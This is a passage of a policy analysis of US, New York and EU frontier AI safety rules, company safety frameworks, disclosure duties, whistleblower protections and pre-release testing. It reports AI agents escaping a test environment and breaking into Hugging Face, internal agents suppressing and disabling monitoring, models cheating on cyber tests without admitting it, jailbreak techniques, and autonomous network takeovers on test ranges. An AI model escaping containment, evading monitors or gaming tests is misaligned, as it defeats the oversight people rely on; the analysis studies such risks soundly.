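CSIS compared nine instruments in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. Eight also include security measures such as protecting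 the model weights. Anthropic's proposal does not, which CSIS found surprising given how valuable the weights are.

CSIS argues that the texts came out so alike because the same people and companies shaped them together between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped to write both the Code and the California report. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta commented on nearly all the texts. State legislators also borrowed from one another, and New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once it had passed. CSIS thinks the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules, is an unlikely explanation, because President Biden's 2023 order came before the AI Act and influenced its negotiators.

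That explanation is convincing, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the measures work than if nine groups had reached it independently. A fairly small circle of people revised one another's drafts, and provisions that the industry strongly opposed tended to disappear along the way. CSIS itself describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone could accept. The agreement still helps companies, which can meet most of their duties in several places with much the same work.

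### A worked case: two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February defined them by who receives help and how much damage those people could do.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
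|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, controls on who gets exemptions, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
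| CB-2: novel weapons | Significantly help, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for much stronger attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |

In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The wording is deliberately cautious, because a company can treat a model as being over a threshold without proving that it is, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 in 2025.

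Opus 5 therefore needed the protections in the first row of the table. Filters check for dangerous material whatever a user asks, and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions. When Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5, it again assumed CB-1 capabilities and used the same chemical and biological protections as for Opus 5. A framework is supposed to work this way, so that the company settles the safeguards in advance and doesn't have to argue about them again at every launch.

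The upper threshold, CB-2, has been harder to apply. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card for two stronger models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Two weeks before that, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new definition covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The February definition covered models that could significantly help a team that already had experts, but it also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Mythos 5 may well have come closer to the old threshold than to the new one, but the damage requirement makes it impossible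 to be sure.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification and has a reasonable case, since "significant help" is hard to measure and replacing a scarce specialist is arguably what would make such an attack possible. But a reader of the June system card can't tell how much the verdict depended on the tests and how much on the new wording.

The tests themselves also leave room for doubt. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence on the next version, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. It noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May. Anthropic had already explained in its review of the policy that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but that those tests aren't enough to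 show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but the company has a more powerful model by the time one ends.

### Is it enough to hold companies to their own words?

One advantage of self-written frameworks is that a company can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law. Once a framework is public, employees, journalists and regulators can compare it with what the company does. Anthropic says that having to meet its own ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better filters.

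In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic could identify these lapses because the policy set specific requirements rather than vague principles. It responded to the late evaluations partly by lengthening the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but the change also shows that a company can resolve a breach by changing its own rule.

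#### Vague promises

A company can protect itself by promising very little. CSIS collects several attempts to grade what companies have done so far, and the results are mostly poor:

- SaferAI rated the risk management of companies with published frameworks as "weak to very weak" and gave the best of them 34 percent.
- The Seoul Commitment Tracker gave Anthropic a B– and other leading companies a C or worse.
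- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative were more positive, finding a great deal of overlap between company frameworks and the measures in the EU Code. The findings are compatible because a framework can cover every topic in the Code and still commit the company to very little on each. The grades also warrant some caution because the graders chose their own standards, some graders campaign for stricter rules, and the 2025 results predate the state laws.

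More precise wording solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks precise, since it is met when AI helps to double the pace at which capabilities improve. In its August report, the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR saw the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

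On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. The company hasn't published those forecasts, so readers can't check them. Under its policy, meeting the threshold mainly leads to more logging of its own AI development, more security research, systematic checks for misalignment, and reports with outside review, but doesn't require the company to stop development.

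#### Rewritten promises

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it lacked them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that unclear test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the US government had shown little interest. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might also be beyond any single company; RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not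 possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement relayed by Firstpost.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, which it must then match.

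This leaves out the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. That case may also be the usual one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Critics were angry about the broken promise as well as the new text. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the pledge had always depended on what rivals did, the original policy could have said so. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions, and called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

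A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change and argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. Its writer would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if they had expected others to treat every later change as suspect. This is a fair point, because nobody in 2023 could have written a good policy for the models of 2026. But a promise to pause is most valuable when the company would rather not pause, and the company both judges the merits of each revision and gains commercially from looser rules.

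Anthropic has replaced the pledge with public goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters by 1 January 2027 at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme combined. The company reported meeting it early, in October, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was specific, but it included no consequence for any model if the company failed.

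Anthropic slowed down even without the pledge. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, but they are poor evidence that frameworks work, because no published threshold determined when the delay began or will determine when it ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. It concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

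#### What the law adds

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, because the company can be penalized for ignoring its framework and must give reasons for any material change. A revision like version 3.0 would still be lawful if the company published it with an explanation. Since a company can be penalized for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a modest one and keeping it, lawyers have a good reason to recommend modest promises.

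Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The legal duty to comply therefore probably applies to those frameworks, while the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still cover the voluntary policy.

California could ask for more detailed frameworks. Ziosi and the other members of the Carnegie group list the right level of detail among the early choices that will shape the law for years. More detail would make breaches easier to prove, but frameworks would go out of date faster and companies would rewrite them more often. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of future safeguards because it found them too rigid.

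More fundamentally, someone other than the company has to decide how much safety is enough. Anthropic's own argument for version 3.0 supports this, because if competition makes it unsafe for one company to keep a strict promise alone, the promise has to bind its competitors too. Amodei now wants rules that do this. The principles for legislation in his November essay, as summarised by Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), include safety and security standards tied to what models can do, and would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that falls short. Neither California's law nor New York's contains such a standard.

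## Public disclosure and reports to government

A published framework shows outsiders what a company has promised, but they also need its test results to judge whether it kept the promise. Some of those results are unsafe to publish, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would help anyone trying to do the same. Under the disclosure laws, the public therefore gets the framework and the system card, regulators get some confidential reports, and employees who know more than either get some protection if they speak up.

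### What each group sees

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and developers of any size to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. Under the text in AGORA, a smaller developer's report needs only a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers can meet the requirement by including this information in a system card.

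California doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Journalists can't get these summaries or reports of critical safety incidents through a public records request.

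New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach it. Gluck thinks the change of verb may indicate a slightly higher standard but may make no practical difference.

In the EU, regulators see much more than the public does. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also give the AI Office their full framework and a full report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time of release. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

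California and New York let companies black out what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, but neither law requires the company to send it to the state. An investigator could presumably demand it later, but investigations usually start after something has gone wrong.

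| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Frameworks from large developers; transparency reports from all frontier developers | Same | Summary of training content; from signatories, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed |
| Regulators only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus ownership and contact details | Technical documentation on request; from signatories, full frameworks and model reports |
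| Insiders | Protection for employees who work on safety risks | No clause of its own; general labour law applies | EU whistleblower directive |
| What companies may keep from the public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | Same | Commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards |

### New York's register and its new office

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 with a statement listing their business names and addresses, their main owners and three contacts. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model changes owner.

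The Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement is much closer to registration than to licensing, because the Act gives the state no grounds for refusing a company that files accurately and pays its share of the costs. Registration was the milder of the two options that Sam Altman put to the Senate in 2023.

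The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The companies DIGIT oversees pay its running costs. They must send it their summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they and the office agree on another schedule, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

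DIGIT has two advantages over its Californian counterpart. First, it can write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements, and the Act mentions requiring companies to submit their frameworks as one possibility. Second, a research centre that Hochul has set up at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* puts the centre's staff at 80 researchers. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to review incident reports but doesn't assign anyone to read frameworks.

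### What insiders may reveal

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and Senator Wiener added the disclosure duties that summer. Protecting whistleblowers helps enforce those duties because California has no inspectors inside AI companies, and an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a published document is false. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended such protection. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative praised them for stressing the subject but thought they had paid too little attention to best practice abroad.

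SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

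If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the notices of employees' rights but thought the protections fell short overall. The narrow definition of a covered employee is a serious weakness. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reports of dangers that may be legal, which matters in a field with so few binding safety standards. But it doesn't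 cover contractors, or an engineer who discovers such a danger while working on something else. (Gluck's comparison describes contractors as covered, but the statute mentions only employees.) Someone who sees only one part of a project may also struggle to connect it to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that the protection extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Adding former employees seems especially useful, since people often speak out only after they have left. The proposal would still exclude current employees who don't work on safety, unless legislators also change the definition.

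The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. An earlier text, as described by the law firm Jones Walker, banned retaliation against employees who told the developer or the attorney general about activities that might pose an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. It is unclear why New York's legislators dropped the clause, but they may reasonably have thought it unnecessary because the state's general labour law already protects people, including contractors and former employees, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Compared with California's law, New York's mainly lacks an anonymous reporting channel, notices to staff and a yearly public summary of whistleblowers' reports by the attorney general.

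European protection is wider. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former workers and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it protects people who report breaches, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The case for starting with disclosure depends on three claims: developers hold the information, detailed rules go out of date quickly, and outsiders can check whether developers keep a promise once it is public.

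Developers clearly hold the information. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were reported by the company itself and most may have been minor, but no outsider could have compiled the list.

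Disclosure laws don't necessarily bring this information out. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish a count of this kind, and the figure appeared in a lawsuit about an attack that was already public. Companies can also disclose only what their monitoring has caught. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

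Detailed rules go out of date. If legislators had written a list of biology tests into law in 2024, companies would now be running several that their models pass easily and that no longer reveal much. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out a standard reporting format. A rule requiring developers to report the name of each test, the version of the model tested and how many attempts the model had would still work today.

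Whether outsiders can check a published promise depends on the promise, and the best-documented attempt so far had a mixed result.

### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company would assign each model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

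In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish these tiers for any of its three major releases since then: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards also lacked sections matching the four risks, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, relaying a report in Fortune. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

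OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to the most severe risks, and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI says the newer document explains how those practices correspond to regulators' requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework does not separately assess loss of control, a risk that the Hugging Face attack had just made more pressing.

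If the May document is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, OpenAI's answer seems weak. A large developer must summarise in its transparency report the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should probably have included them for the risks the law covers. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework. The tier for manipulation may not matter in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. OpenAI's best defence is that its cyber rating and other published results convey the same information in another form, but that defence doesn't cover loss of control.

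The Midas Project, a small group with no special access, found the gap by comparing public documents, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But it couldn't tell from those documents whether OpenAI had done the assessments or, if it had, whether they were any good.

### Does disclosure change anything?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Even with verification, SB 53 would allow a company to publish an honest report that its model is dangerous and release the model the same day, as long as the company's own framework permitted this.

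Defenders reply that disclosure was always meant as a first step to inform later policy, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie group agree that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They add that other governments can learn from California's experience, since many will want to know that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its release. Several of the group now work for organisations the law regulates or relies on, which does not refute their argument but is relevant to readers. The group discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI, and that another writer now works for California's emergency office.

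Events in November give this reply some support. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also have developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. So California moved towards stricter rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect. But the reasons given in the announcement were dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and concern about AI systems that build their successors. The incidents seem to have influenced the recommendations more than developers' disclosures and reports did. The recommendations also still need legislation, and legislators can't introduce bills until 7 December.

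Bonta has also used OpenAI's published statements against it, alleging among other things that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so the promises may matter more under these older laws than under SB 53. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

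### Long documents that are hard to compare

Companies also choose what to measure, and each reports results on its own scale. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI has one set of levels in its Preparedness Framework and another in its Frontier Governance Framework. Even a system card of more than 200 pages can leave a reader unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports, but Gluck points out that there are no clear benchmarks for doing so. The RAISE Act does not include this encouragement.

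The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, is one of two outside scorecards meant to help compare companies. It scores them on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The academics had revised the indicators and added companies with low scores, so the fall probably overstates how much disclosure declined across the industry.

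The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower.

The two scorecards measure different things. IBM's models aren't at the frontier, and much of what the transparency index covers, such as the sources of training data, has little to do with catastrophic risk. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe. Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can only serve as a baseline for judging the law.

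Official figures on SB 53's first year aren't available yet. From 1 January 2027 California must produce yearly reports on the critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports that officials have reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it can't be used to compare companies. New York's first report is due a year later. New York is better placed than California to make the companies' own documents comparable, because DIGIT could prescribe a common format without new legislation.

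## Testing before release

Most of the test results in a system card come from pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or invited outsiders examine a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before users get access. Every law covered so far relies on such tests to some degree, but none requires a developer to pass an outsider's test before release. Kevin Hassett's idea of releasing only models proven safe would change that and make policy depend far more on the tests than it does now.

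### What testers measure

Testers who examine dangerous capabilities want to know how much harm a determined person could do with a model, so they usually switch its filters off.

Testers who examine safeguards leave the filters on and try to get round them. They tend to succeed eventually, so they usually report how much effort it took. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could bypass every system it had tested. But the time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Hours of human work may not be the right measure for long, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal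 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Other tests look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as ignoring limits, hiding mistakes or sabotaging work. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, by taking shortcuts that were out of scope or against the rules. When asked, the models didn't reliably report the cheating, and it often didn't appear in their written reasoning.

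A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. For example, strong filters against customer misuse do little to stop a model from overstepping its instructions when the developer's own engineers use it.

### From access to report

Testers' findings depend on the access the developer gives them. With the public product, they learn only what any user could. With an unreleased version, they can warn the developer of problems in time to fix them, though further training may make the released model different from the one they tested. Testing a version with reduced or removed safeguards shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. Developers frequently give such versions to CAISI, the US government's testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A few testers also see a model's written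 reasoning or internal workings, which can help them tell whether the model detected that it was being tested.

The testers then build tasks that match a threat. For cyberattacks, AISI uses "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

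The model gets a goal, some tools and a token limit, and works alone. Testers repeat the exercise because the same model approaches the task differently each time. They also have to read the records of what it did, because it may have scored well by cheating, without having the skill, or failed because the task was broken. They then report their findings to the developer and sometimes publish them.

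### Weak attempts and low scores

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, and a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is. The token budget alone can change the result. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it says this limit understates the models' abilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

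On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A criminal with money would use more. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working over many steps. AISI used a simple one for its timed tasks.

A developer has some incentive to elicit a model's capabilities poorly, since a low score can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier launch. Readers can partly guard against this if the test report gives the budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts, and how performance changed as the budget grew. If performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

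### Who tests, and what a bad result requires

Developers do most of the testing, since they have the model first and know it best. Some also work with private specialists. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of OpenAI's model against current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses.

AISI tests closed models before release through voluntary arrangements with developers. It is a research organisation inside a government department and cannot demand access to a model or block its release. It can test open-weight models without an arrangement because anyone can download them. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

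The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became obvious in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). OpenAI seems to have kept cooperating, because AISI later published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But if OpenAI had refused, AISI would have had no recourse under British law.

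CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons and attacks, but outsiders can then do little to check the work.

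In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to models, for cyber capabilities only. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to create the classified test that determines which models the scheme covers (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted the government to get 14 days with a model instead of the 30 in the final order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

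The signed order also gave the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, a consulting role that the May draft lacked. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the scheme might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial (red-team) testing. According to CSIS, the Act doesn't require third-party evaluation, so developers can do this themselves.

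| Tester or rule | Footing | What a bad result requires |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Its safety framework, backed by state law | The safeguards its framework prescribes, and a published summary |
| UK AISI | Voluntary arrangements | Nothing automatic |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Nothing automatic |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access; classified cyber benchmark | The government can designate the model as covered, but the developer need not delay it |
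| EU AI Act | Binding duty on the developer | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risk |

In the United States, what happens after a bad test result depends mostly on commitments the developer wrote. In August 2026 OpenAI said its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI's own framework determined what safeguards that finding required. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make evaluation before release mandatory, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam (2026).

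Voluntary testing can still improve a product. In 2025 CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of protections OpenAI had built in, but CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI was glad to fix the flaws because they threatened its own customers and it could fix them without giving up the product. It would be much harder to persuade a company to delay a profitable model because it might harm people who aren't its customers.

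### AISI's simulated network attacks

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

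The Last Ones was a fairly easy target because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The company's computers have automated protection, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it completed, after infrastructure problems cut off a twelfth (CursDeGuvernare, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero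 Energy”*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in earlier ranges.

AISI attached many caveats. It had turned the models' safeguards off, no human security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably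 break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### How much ten attempts can show

It is tempting to read 3 of 10 and then 6 of 10 as a doubling of skill. Ten attempts are too few for that. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with the result. By the standard exact method, the intervals are:

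- 3 of 10: about 7 to 65 percent
- 6 of 10: about 26 to 88 percent

Both results are consistent with any true success rate from 26 to 65 percent. The two versions of Mythos Preview finished nine of the twenty attempts between them. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The later version was probably better, but the gap is weaker evidence of that than the fact that it also solved Cooling Tower.

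A result of zero is even easier to misread. Suppose a model really succeeds 26 percent of the time. The chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

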